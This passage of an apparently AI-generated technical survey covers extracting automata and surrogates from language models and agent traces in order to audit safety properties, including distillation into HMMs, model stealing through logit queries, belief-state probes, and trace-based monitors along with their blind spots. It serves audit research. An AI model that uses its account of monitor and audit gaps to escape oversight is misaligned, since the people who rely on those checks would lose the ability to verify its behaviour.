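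In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) introduced GeLaTo, a system that uses an HMM with 4,096 hidden states. They distilled the HMM from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large by maximising the probability it assigned to 32-token texts sampled from that model, which amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the two.

GeLaTo handles only keyword conditions. Its successor, Ctrl-G, accepts any condition that a DFA can express. In Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, the HMM has 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. The team distilled it from 5 million samples of TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Let Aₜ(z, s) be the probability that the finished text satisfies the condition, given that the HMM is in state z and the DFA in state s after t tokens. The algorithm works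 backwards from the last token, n, where Aₙ(z, s) is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise:

Aₜ(z, s) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) Σₓ P(x | z′) Aₜ₊₁(z′, δ(s, x))

The computing time is proportional to the length of the text, the number of transitions in the DFA and the square of the number of hidden states. An auditor could run the same calculation with a DFA that accepts every text containing a forbidden phrase. This would give the exact probability that the HMM produces the phrase, but it would be informative about the language model only if the HMM were a faithful copy.

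More hidden states should make the copy better, but an ordinary transition matrix grows with the square of their number. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a product of two sparse matrices. For 262,144 states, this reduces the number of entries from 69 billion to about 270 million. On two standard text collections, Text8 and LM1B, this design gave the best results at the time among models that allow exact calculations. It also matched the performance of ordinary matrices with much less computation. The team trained these models on the text itself, so the results do not measure how closely they can copy a language model.

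Because of the memory limit, adding more states probably won't be enough on its own. Going from 4,096 to 262,144 hidden states adds at most six bits of information about the context. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues distilled HMMs from GPT-2 Large, a sparse HMM with 16,384 states was not significantly better than a dense one with 1,024 states that needed about as much computation.

Their own solution is a hybrid. The language model reads the text so far, and a small added layer converts its internal activations into probabilities for the HMM's hidden states. The HMM then predicts the continuation:

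Q(continuation | text so far) = Σ_z P(z | text so far) · P(continuation | z)

The hybrid's perplexity was 60% lower than a standard HMM's on the next token but only 10–15% lower on continuations, so most of the benefit disappears after a few tokens. If a standard HMM is as far from its source as the trigram automaton was from the LSTM, a 10–15% improvement leaves most of the gap. The team also built a hybrid with 152,100 hidden states for Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter model that describes images.

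The hybrid is less convenient for auditing than a standalone automaton. It can estimate how likely a forbidden phrase is after a particular prompt, but the language model has to process that prompt first, so checking all prompts would again mean going through them one at a time.

### Why steering needs less fidelity than auditing

Ctrl-G lets the language model write the text and uses the HMM only to adjust the probability of each next token:

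P(next token | text so far, condition) ∝ P_LM(next token | text so far) · P_HMM(condition | text so far, next token)

If a token would make the condition impossible to satisfy, the second factor is zero and the system never chooses that token. This holds even if the HMM approximates the language model poorly, because the DFA determines which texts satisfy the condition. In story-writing tests, Ctrl-G satisfied every key-phrase and length requirement. GPT-4, which received the requirements as instructions, satisfied 57% of them when continuing a story and 36% when inserting text into one. Human raters preferred GPT-4's continuations but rated Ctrl-G's insertions slightly higher.

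Steering also works despite errors that would invalidate an audit. If the HMM overestimates the probability of meeting the condition by a factor of ten for every possible next token, the factor cancels when the system rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and the output doesn't change. An auditor who read the HMM's estimate directly would get a probability ten times too high.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues' experiments on toxic language illustrate how weakly steering can depend on fidelity. On one measure of toxicity, GPT-2 Large scored 0.254. Steering with a standard HMM reduced this to 0.016, and the hybrid reduced it to 0.015. The hybrid was a clearly better model of GPT-2's continuations, yet it made almost no difference to the result. (These experiments used a toxicity classifier rather than a DFA, so they offer no guarantee about any single text.)

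Fidelity does affect how natural the text sounds. GeLaTo's output quality improved during distillation as the HMM matched GPT-2 more closely. A system that only blocks impossible tokens may let the model write an unrelated sentence and then attach the required ending. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) addresses this weakness by adding a distilled HMM to a method that otherwise permits any token with at least one valid completion, however unlikely. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) uses a distilled HMM to control the format of a model's answers.

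The training samples limit what an auditor could learn from these HMMs. The HMMs for GPT-2 Large were trained on texts of about 32 tokens, and the one for TULU2-7B was trained on story continuations. Neither kind of text resembles a long conversation with a user who is trying to provoke a harmful answer.

If a safety property can be written as a DFA, a developer may do better to enforce it during generation than to estimate how often the model violates it. A DFA that rejects a forbidden phrase can keep the phrase out of every output if it covers every way the phrase can be split into tokens. The guarantee holds only while the developer controls how the model generates text, and the same idea can still appear in other words.

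## Low-rank structure in the logits of large language models

The HMMs in the previous section need twice as many hidden states for every extra bit of context they store. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that open language models have a simpler structure when described by their logits instead of their probabilities. This suggests a different surrogate that updates a vector of real numbers linearly, as a WFA does, but turns it into probabilities with a softmax.

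### The extended logit matrix

For a context u and a next token z, the centred logit is

L(z | u) = ln P(z | u) − (average of ln P(z′ | u) over all tokens z′)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their centred logits are about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Applying the softmax function to these numbers gives back the probabilities.

The extended logit matrix has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a next token z. The entry in row h and column (f, z) is L(z | hf), the logit of z after the model has read h followed by f. If the columns cover all possible futures, row h contains everything needed to generate text after h.

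The Hankel matrix also pairs prefixes with suffixes, but each entry is the value of a whole string. Entries in the logit matrix describe single next tokens, like those in the table from Weiss and colleagues' 2019 method. The logit matrix uses the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, which greatly affects its rank.

In almost every language model, the part of the matrix where the only future is the empty string has low rank. The logits there are a linear function of the network's last internal vector, so the rank is at most the length of that vector. This bound doesn't apply to longer futures, because the network processes each combination of history and future separately. Golowich and colleagues point out that the rank could then grow exponentially with the length of the strings.

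### How fast the singular values fall

Golowich and colleagues measured five trained models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. They took 200-character passages from Wikipedia, used the beginnings of some as histories and the ends of others as futures, and paired every history with every future. The largest tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. With a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table that size would have 10 trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability after each future alone.

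The singular values roughly followed a power law:

σᵢ ≈ C · i^(−α)

The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and slightly above ½ for most of the trained models. It was about 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training, so the structure comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

The value ½ is a dividing line because the error of the best rank-r approximation depends on the squares of the singular values it leaves out:

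relative error = √( Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ᵣ₎ i^(−2α) / Σᵢ i^(−2α) )

If α is above ½, the sum in the denominator stays bounded as the matrix grows, so a fixed rank can achieve any desired relative error. If α is below ½, the sum grows without limit, and a fixed rank captures a share of it that shrinks toward zero. A good approximation then needs a rank proportional to the size of the matrix, which is exponential in the length of the strings.

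A fixed rank can still be enormous. With α = 0.536, the relative error in an unlimited matrix shrinks only as r^(−0.036), so halving the error would take about 230 million times the rank. The exponent is also close enough to ½ that small changes matter. Golowich and colleagues found essentially the same exponent in smaller parts of each table, but it tends to fall slightly as the tables grow, which they suggest is caused by a small bump in the first few singular values. The measurements are good evidence of unusual structure in tables of this size, but weaker evidence that some fixed rank would be enough for all strings.

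They also converted the approximate logits back into probabilities and measured the average KL divergence from the model. This divergence fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, again following a power law. These figures cover only the 50 tokens in the table, so they provide little evidence about a forbidden token that the model considers unlikely. Tests with 200 tokens, or with 50 random ones, gave similar results.

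### Relations between prompts

When a matrix has low rank, many of its rows are approximately weighted sums of other rows. For a language model, this means its behaviour after one prompt can be approximated by combining its behaviour after others. Some of these relations reflect meaning. The row for a sentence about a Nigerian airfield was closest to the row for one about a Canadian air base, and the row for a sentence about a German submarine was closest to the row for one about a German floatplane. The relations largely held when the tokens in the continuations were shuffled, and in other trained models.

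Golowich and colleagues also used the relations to generate text. They fitted weights vₕ that express the row of a target prompt as a sum of the rows of up to 40,000 other Wikipedia fragments. At each step they ran OLMo-1b on every fragment followed by the tokens generated so far, and sampled the next token from

softmax( Σₕ vₕ · logits after h and the new tokens )

Over 15 tokens, this method stayed closer to the model's own predictions than OLMo-1b did when given only the last five tokens. It also did better than weights fitted to the first new token alone, which worked well at first but soon produced incoherent text. The relations therefore hold for whole continuations. However, the network still processes the new tokens at every step and does much of the computation, so the experiment doesn't produce a standalone surrogate.

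### Logit rank and switched affine networks

A model has logit rank d if no table of this kind has a rank above d. Golowich and colleagues prove that, for strings of a fixed length T, low logit rank corresponds to a simple machine, a time-varying input-switched affine network (ISAN). An ISAN keeps a vector x of d numbers. At step t it samples a token and then multiplies the vector by a matrix chosen by that token:

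zₜ ~ softmax( Bₜ xₜ₋₁ ),  xₜ = A(zₜ, t) xₜ₋₁

A language model can be written as such a machine with d dimensions if and only if its logit matrix has rank at most d at every split between history and future. The corresponding theorem for WFAs uses the rank of the Hankel matrix.

| | WFA | Time-varying ISAN |
|---|---|---|
| State update | Multiply by the token's matrix | Multiply by the token's matrix for that position |
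| Output | A linear function of the state | Softmax of a linear function of the state |
| Negative probabilities | Possible | Impossible |
| Size needed to copy 40 random bits | About 10¹² states | 40 dimensions |

The last row shows why logarithms help. Suppose a model writes 40 random bits and then repeats them, getting each one right with probability 0.99. The centred logit of a 1 in the second half is about +2.3 if the original bit was 1 and −2.3 if it was 0, so all the logits are linear functions of 40 numbers, one for each bit. In the table of probabilities, however, the rows for the 2⁴⁰ possible first halves are linearly independent, so a WFA needs at least 2⁴⁰ states. Similarly, an ISAN would need only about 300 dimensions for the lookup task described earlier, for which an automaton needs about 10²⁷ states.

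The matrices of a time-varying ISAN can change at every position. Golowich and colleagues show that an ordinary ISAN, with one matrix per token, can simulate it with T · d dimensions, where T is the string length and d is the rank. For strings of 1,000 tokens and a rank of 4,000, that is 4 million dimensions.

### Learning a surrogate by queries

Two theorems guarantee surrogates that are close to the original in total variation distance, the measure that best suits an audit. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) consider models whose table of probabilities P(future | history) has rank at most S, which include every HMM with S hidden states. The learner submits a history and receives a random continuation. Liu and Moitra prove that the number of queries and the running time can be polynomial in S, the alphabet size, the string length and the desired accuracy.

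Their algorithm stores a few basis histories for each position and expresses every other history as a weighted sum of them. With each new token, it switches to the next position's basis, and repeated switches can make small errors grow exponentially. To prevent this, the algorithm corrects the weights at every step by minimising a KL divergence.

The theorem does not cover large language models, because their probability tables do not have low rank. If an auditor samples histories from such a model, each leads to almost entirely different continuations. The table's rows therefore barely overlap, and none is a weighted sum of the others.

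*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves a similar result for logits. It assumes that the learner can obtain the logits after any string, and that a low-rank table approximately matches them on average.

1. For each position, store some basis histories and a set of test futures, with the model's logits for each combination.
2. Sample strings from the model. Solve a linear program that expresses each beginning of a string as a weighted sum of basis histories, with a limit on the size of the weights.
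3. Use these sums to predict the model's logits on further futures. If a prediction is too far off, add that future to the test set and start again.
4. Stop when a batch of samples reveals no such error.

The procedure resembles L*, which also adds a column to its table when a counterexample reveals a missing distinction. With logit rank d, each position can produce only about d such counterexamples, up to logarithmic factors.

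Some commercial models return samples rather than logits. The learner can estimate logits from samples, but the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the size of the logits. Sampling at a high temperature, which makes the probabilities more even, avoids this growth if the developer allows it.

### The gap between the theorem and real models

The guarantee requires the average error of the rank-d table to be below about d^(−9.5), even before allowing for the length of the strings and the size of the vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues measured this error on OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens, and found that it fell roughly as d^(−0.1).

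At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) the rank. Raising the rank from 5 to 500, the full range tested, reduces the error by only 37%. At rank 500, the theorem would require an error below about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Raising the rank doesn't help, because the requirement tightens much faster than the error falls. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave open whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on d.

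The bound on the number of queries is also far from practical. It grows with T¹³ and d⁴, and for strings of T = 100 tokens and a rank of d = 1,000, these two factors alone come to 10³⁸. A worst-case bound can be very pessimistic, though. A simplified version of the algorithm did run on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and produced a rank-4,000 model that continued the prompt "Once upon a time".

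The surrogate's text is readable but often odd. One story introduces an upset baby bear, who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". Another begins with a family in a big house and continues "One day was a little girl". The surrogate reproduces the vocabulary and much of the grammar of the stories, but two sample sentences are too few to measure its fidelity. TinyStories-8M is tiny by current standards but writes coherent simple stories, so the surrogate has visibly lost some of that coherence.

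### Belief states inside a transformer

A different line of research looks for a linear state inside the network. Suppose an observer knows the HMM that produces some text but sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state the HMM might be in. After a token x, the belief η becomes

η′ = η T(x) / ( η T(x) **1** )

T(x) contains the probabilities of producing x while moving between hidden states, and **1** is a column of ones. This is the state update of a WFA, rescaled so that the numbers add up to 1.

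In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings from HMMs. They then fitted a linear map from the residual stream, the vector that a transformer's layers pass along at each token, to the correct belief state. For an HMM with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal within a triangle. A two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional vectors closely reproduced this fractal. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so the linear map had not simply created it.

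A second HMM had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same probabilities for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. However, the beliefs were missing from the final layer and appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. This matters for methods like Adriaensen and Maene's, which use a transformer's final activations as its state, because in this network those activations had lost distinctions that affect later tokens.

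*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends the account to attention, which it interprets as moving information around the space of beliefs.

The first experiments used HMMs with three to five hidden states. A model of ordinary text would need far more belief dimensions than its residual stream has, so it would have to compress them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) shows one way this can happen. The training data combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional state, into a single stream of tokens. Tracking the processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformers used about ten dimensions and represented each process in its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

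This could make inspection easier, because five small machines are easier to understand than one with 243 states. But tracking the processes separately loses information when they depend on each other in ways that are not visible in the tokens. Even then, the transformers tended to track them separately early in training, which made their predictions less accurate. An auditor who examined each part separately could miss behaviour that arises from such a dependence. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) finds a similar separation in transformers trained on two interacting agents, with a linear representation of each agent's beliefs.

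### Belief states in larger models and more natural text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used a hidden process with eight states to steer a language model's writing, then trained a second model on the text. The second model's activations contained a noisy version of an ideal observer's belief about the current state. Much of this may reflect recognition of the current style rather than knowledge of the process, because a control model that had seen the eight states just as often scored only about 0.08 lower in R².

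Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model strings of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs, without further training. After enough letters, linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the belief represented at the last ten positions shifted the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief, so the models appear to use these beliefs.

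A high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because for three of the four families of HMM, activations from strings with little or no memory also allowed surprisingly accurate estimates of the beliefs. The difference between the results for these strings and the real ones did follow the theory, and this is more persuasive evidence. The HMMs may also not be typical, since their low entropy makes their strings fairly predictable.

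In most cases, Balcells and colleagues could read better predictions from the inner layers than the model output. A surrogate built from those layers might therefore predict the HMM more accurately than the network does, and so be unfaithful to the network. Omlin and Giles's DFAs had the same problem. A more basic obstacle to using belief states for extraction is that fitting the linear maps requires the correct beliefs, and therefore the HMM that produced the data, which nobody has for ordinary text.

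### Whether an auditor could inspect or check such a surrogate

A low-rank surrogate can still be large. An ISAN with 4,000 dimensions needs a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix for each token at each position. Each matrix has 16 million entries, twice the 8 million parameters of the entire TinyStories model. The algorithm of Golowich and colleagues avoids writing out these matrices by storing histories, futures and logits, but it must then solve a linear program for every token it generates. The algorithm therefore produces a procedure for imitating the model rather than a machine whose parts an auditor can examine.

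As with a WFA, the individual dimensions may not mean anything. But because the model is linear, if each token multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, the current logits are a sum of contributions from the starting state and each earlier token. An auditor could use this to trace a particular output back to the tokens that led to it, but only one string at a time.

Checking all strings at once is harder for an ISAN than for a WFA. Adding up a WFA's matrices for every possible next token gives the total weight of all continuations, and Ctrl-G relies on a similar sum. This doesn't work for an ISAN because the softmax divides by a different number in every state. The softmax also gives every token a positive probability, so no sequence is impossible, and an auditor can ask only how likely a forbidden one is.

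Even a search for one bad string can be infeasible. Suppose a string of 0s and 1s splits the nodes of a graph into two groups. With a construction that Golowich and colleagues give for parities, an ISAN with one dimension per edge can make a forbidden token's final logit rise with the number of edges between the groups. Deciding whether any string raises this logit above a given threshold is then the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard. An auditor could still estimate how often the ISAN misbehaves by sampling from it, but sampling from the original model would avoid any errors introduced by extraction.

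## Automata over restricted outputs and over an agent's actions

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes most extraction methods impractical, but an auditor often needs only a small part of what a model can write. The auditor needs the probabilities of only a few words to find out which professions a model associates with men and women, and only the order of a coding assistant's actions to find out whether it tests its work before submitting it. An alphabet of a few dozen symbols is enough for either question. The auditor can obtain one by restricting the model's output or by replacing each action with a short label.

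### Learning a constrained language model

*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) restricts an LLM's output with a second automaton, the guide, whose states determine which symbols may come next. A symbol can be a whole word or phrase, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At each step, forbidden symbols get probability zero. A sampling rule may also drop all but the few most likely symbols, and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A query-based learner then extracts a PDFA of the constrained model over the guide's small alphabet.

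The restriction can itself create new behaviour. In one of their examples, a small PDFA outputs b first with probability 0.7, and after b it stops with probability 0.2 at each step. Keeping only the two most likely symbols removes the option to stop after b, so 70% of the strings never end.

Zero probabilities can also make the learner create unnecessary states. The congruence described earlier, which *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) also uses, puts two prefixes in the same state if every continuation leads to equivalent predictions. In a constrained model, many continuations can never occur, but the model still returns a prediction when queried on them. Suppose only a can follow either of two prefixes, and the predictions agree after any number of a's but would differ after a b. This congruence gives the two prefixes separate states, although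 nothing the constrained model generates could reveal the difference.

Carrasco and colleagues therefore compare only continuations that can occur. Write L(u) for the next-symbol distribution after u. Two possible prefixes u and v are equivalent if

L(uw) = L(vw) up to the chosen equivalence, for every w such that uw and vw are both possible

All impossible strings form one more class, which the learner can ignore. The definition also requires equivalent distributions to give zero probability to the same symbols, because otherwise the relation would not be transitive. A prefix that allows only *a* could match two prefixes that allow both *a* and *b*, even if those two differ after *b*.

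The new congruence never needs more states than the old one for possible strings, and the learner makes fewer queries because it follows only symbols with positive probability. On random PDFAs with about 1,000 states and mostly impossible transitions, the learner was about 24 times faster than the standard algorithm.

### Professions and random numbers

In their first case study, Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 complete sentences about what a man or a woman "was trained in", with ten fields to choose from. They kept the two most likely fields. GPT-2's tokenizer represents "medicine" as one token if a space precedes it and as three tokens otherwise, so they tried it with and without the space.

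| Subject of the sentence | With leading spaces | Without leading spaces |
|---|---|---|
| The man | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

An auditor would reach different conclusions from the two columns and could easily misread the numbers. With leading spaces, engineering has probability zero for women only because it was not among the top two of the ten fields. Since the guide allows only 20 complete sentences, an auditor could query the model on all of them without extracting an automaton.

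The second case study is a better test of extraction, because the guide allows numbers of any length. GPT-2 generated numbers between 0 and 1, digit by digit. The team compared 10,000 samples from the model with 10,000 from a PDFA that took at most 30 seconds to learn. Statistical tests found no significant difference in the numbers or their lengths. But with samples of this size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, would often miss a gap of less than about 0.02.

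The match was worse with a larger alphabet. When the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens and learning took up to 300 seconds, the PDFA still reproduced the distribution of the first digit, but finer tests clearly rejected the match. Those 994 tokens are only a fiftieth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the method's success depends on keeping the alphabet very small.

### Using an automaton for the question

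An automaton can also represent the auditor's test rather than the model. Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, write each test as a regular expression, such as one that matches all phone numbers. Their software, ReLM, converts the expression into an automaton over tokens and searches for matching strings that the model can produce under a given sampling rule. *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025) explains that the search follows only tokens that fit the expression. The search can list the most probable strings first, using a shortest-path algorithm, or draw strings at random to estimate how common they are.

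ReLM extracts no automaton from the model, so there is no fidelity gap. If the expression matches finitely many strings and the search finishes without finding any, the model cannot produce any of those strings under that sampling rule. But the search must run the model along every path that remains open, which is impossible for very large sets of strings. A PDFA avoids this search, but its answers are reliable only to the extent that it matches the model.

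ReLM's results also depend on how text is split into tokens. A string of n characters can split in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and about 3% of the texts that GPT-2 generates without a prompt contain a non-standard split. Kuchnik and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on the same ten fields with 5,000 samples per gender. With standard splits, the model associated medicine, social sciences and art more with women, and computer science, information systems and engineering more with men. When they allowed all splits and let the model generate the whole sentence, most answers were "art" for both genders, partly because the same letters begin words such as "artificial". The statistical evidence of bias was also much weaker, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻²²⁹. Auditors who report on bias therefore need to state which splits their test covered.

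### One machine for a collection of agent traces

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or searching a database, and reads the results before its next step. A trace is the log of one run. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) replaces each message in a trace with a label such as "search" or "edit", then builds one automaton from a collection of traces.

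1. Put the traces in a tree, where they share a branch for as long as their labels agree.
2. Merge all nodes whose incoming label is the same.
3. Remove any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The machines had 7 to 43 states on twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, desktop use, customer service and other tasks. Each state stands for the latest action, so a machine always has one state per action label plus a start state. The small size therefore follows from the method and is not evidence that the agents behave simply. The machines' predictions are practically the same as those of a bigram model, which predicts each action from the previous one.

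Cho and colleagues evaluate the machines by replay fitness:

replay fitness = (steps for which the machine has a transition) / (steps in the trace)

averaged over traces. On held-out traces it was at least 0.997 for every dataset. But replay fitness penalises a machine only for forbidding something that happened, never for allowing something that did not. A machine with a single state that permits every action at any time gets a perfect score. One of the comparison methods produced exactly this machine on ten of the datasets, with a fitness of 1.000 on each.

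A useful machine must also reject some sequences, so Cho and colleagues tested theirs on altered traces. On the eight datasets of real traces with outcome labels, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces. They were weaker at detecting a missing step, accepting 39% of customer-service traces from a telecom setting with one action deleted.

Missing steps can matter a great deal for safety. Suppose some traces of a customer-service agent run "check identity, look up order, issue refund" and others run "look up order, answer question". Because the merged machine's state records only the latest action, the machine also allows "look up order, issue refund", with no identity check. An auditor could add whether the check took place to the state, but would first have to know that it mattered.

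### Predicting the next step and failure

The machines help a language model predict an agent's next action. Cho and colleagues gave a language model the machine's most likely next steps and continuations. On eight datasets, the model's accuracy was 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points higher than with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that summarises successful runs. On retail customer service, it was 65.1%, compared with 52.9%, although the researchers had also used that dataset to choose their prompt format.

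A trained classifier predicted failure from features of each run, such as how surprising its transitions were and how often errors occurred in each state. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.5, so failed runs mostly used the same transitions as successful ones. Much of the signal is available without the machine. On one coding dataset, the machine's features scored 0.813, while simple statistics of the action sequence scored 0.793.

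A simple monitor that flags a run for repeating itself or visiting too few states had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.904 on that dataset. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed. A stricter threshold gave no false alarms but caught only 11% of failures.

Cho and colleagues also suggest that an agent's tools and tasks shape the structure of its behaviour more than the underlying language model does. They built one machine from the customer-service traces of four models, and it replayed each model's held-out traces almost perfectly. This is weak evidence, since all four models had contributed traces to the machine. Machines built from one model's traces and tested on another's are more persuasive evidence, with an average fitness of 0.96 to 0.99, but the models differed in how often they took each transition.

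### Letting a language model choose the labels

Cho and colleagues wrote their labelling rules separately for each dataset. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. The model first proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the responses it receives, then merges categories with similar meanings, and finally labels every step of every run. The Alergia algorithm arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges nodes with statistically similar futures. The result is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next.

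Two states of this chain can have the same label if different behaviour tends to follow them, so a state can encode more than the latest action. Earlier actions can help predict the next one. In Cho and colleagues' traces from one coding agent, the uncertainty about the next action was 1.06 bits given only the last action and 0.80 bits given the last two.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied ATLAS to an agent that tests computer systems for security weaknesses. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 practice systems and learned a chain for each system. They simplified two of the chains, with 57 and 41 states, to seven states each. For the first, they kept only the shortest paths to success. For the second, they kept the most likely transitions and merged groups of states that formed loops, but this hid a step important for success. Such simplification makes the usual strategy easier to read,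 but it would remove the transitions that matter most to an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

When software tracked a smaller model's position in the chain and suggested one step at a time, the model's success rate rose from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60. This shows that the chains contain workable strategies. It doesn't show that they give the right probabilities for the original agent, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no measure of fidelity on held-out runs.

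*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) examines this question more closely. Its software fits a Markov chain to agent traces, tests whether a chain that remembers two steps would fit better, compares how long the chain and the real runs take to succeed, and gives uncertainty intervals. On held-out traces from seven controlled test sets, the chain's estimate of the probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. The paper leaves tests on raw traces from standard agent benchmarks to future work.

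### The cost of the abstraction

None of these tests can show that the labels are right. In one coding dataset, Cho and colleagues reduced 175 commands to seven categories. If running a test and deleting a folder both count as "execute", no analysis of the machine can distinguish them. Cho and colleagues found that replay fitness stayed above 0.998 with coarser labels, but this is weak evidence that the labels are right, because merging labels generally makes a trace easier to replay. With ATLAS, the same language model controlled the agent and labelled its actions, so it could have misunderstood an action in the same way both times.

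Labelling errors also add up over a trace, as token errors do over a string. Traces in that coding dataset average 87 steps. If each label had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 58% of traces of that length would contain at least one error. An auditor could estimate the error rate by having people check a random sample of steps, though this would not reveal whether the categories leave out an important distinction.

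Coverage is a separate problem, because traces show only what the agent did in the tasks someone recorded. A behaviour that occurs in one run in ten has a 12% chance of being absent from all 20 runs on a system. Cho and colleagues prove that, if traces are independent and each of r transitions appears in a trace with probability at least p, then

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

traces are enough to observe them all with probability 1 − δ. For 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 693 traces. Even then, the third step of their method usually deletes a transition that occurred only once, although a single dangerous action may be what the auditor is looking for.

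The last limitation is that the automaton describes logged behaviour, not the network, and more data from the same source would not fix this. The logged behaviour also depends on the tools, instructions and users, so a new tool or a web page with hostile instructions could lead the same network to act in ways that no trace contains. An auditor can query a constrained language model on any string the guide allows, but to test an agent beyond its log, the auditor would have to run it in new situations, which someone would first have to think of.

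## Checking a property on the automaton and carrying the verdict back

An auditor who has extracted an automaton still has to check the safety property on it and then work out what the result means for the network. The difficulty of the check depends on the kind of automaton.

### Searching a DFA

When the extracted automaton is a DFA, the auditor writes a second DFA that accepts the forbidden strings and runs the two in parallel on the same input. The combined machine is called the product, and each of its states is a pair, one state from each DFA. A violation is a path from the starting pair to a pair in which both DFAs accept.

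Suppose a network approves or rejects sequences of three commands: log in, log out and delete. It must never approve a sequence that deletes something while the user is logged out. The extracted DFA has three states:

- A is the start state and accepts. A login leads to B, a delete leads to C, and a logout changes nothing.
- B accepts, and every command leads back to B.
- C rejects, and every command leads back to C.

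The second DFA tracks whether the user is logged in and moves to a permanent "bad" state if a delete occurs while the user is logged out. The search starts from the pair (A, out). A login leads to (B, in), then a logout to (B, out), then a delete to (B, bad). Since B is an accepting state, the sequence "log in, log out, delete" is a violation. The network seems to have learned that a login must come first but not that a logout cancels it.

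If the extracted DFA has m states and the other has k, the search covers at most m·k pairs of states. If the search finds no violation, the extracted DFA has none for inputs of any length.

### Linear equations for a PDFA

The auditor can also use a PDFA to calculate how likely a violation is. For example, in a three-state machine, state 3 could mean that the forbidden sequence bb has occurred.

- State 1, the start state, produces a with probability 0.6 and stays, produces b with probability 0.3 and moves to state 2, or stops with probability 0.1.
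- State 2 produces a with probability 0.5 and returns to state 1, produces b with probability 0.1 and moves to state 3, or stops with probability 0.4.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of ever reaching state 3 from states 1 and 2. Each is an average over the possible next steps:

x₁ = 0.6 x₁ + 0.3 x₂

x₂ = 0.5 x₁ + 0.1

The first equation gives x₁ = 0.75 x₂, and substituting this into the second gives x₂ = 0.16 and x₁ = 0.12. So 12% of the strings the machine generates contain bb. If the automaton's states do not record the forbidden sequence, the auditor first forms the product of the automaton with a DFA that does, then writes one equation for each pair of states.

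The answer is exact for the PDFA but can be sensitive to extraction errors. With a tolerance of 0.1, which is usual for Weiss and colleagues' 2019 method, this machine would match both a network that never produces b in state 2 and one that produces b there with probability 0.2. The probability of bb is 0 for the first network and 0.24 for the second.

### What remains decidable for a WFA

Some questions about WFAs are still easy to answer, such as whether two WFAs give every string the same value. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) explains how to test this.

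1. Combine them into one WFA with n₁ + n₂ states that computes the difference between their values.
2. Start from its start vector and multiply by each symbol's matrix. Keep each result that is not a weighted sum of the vectors already kept, and repeat with the new vectors.
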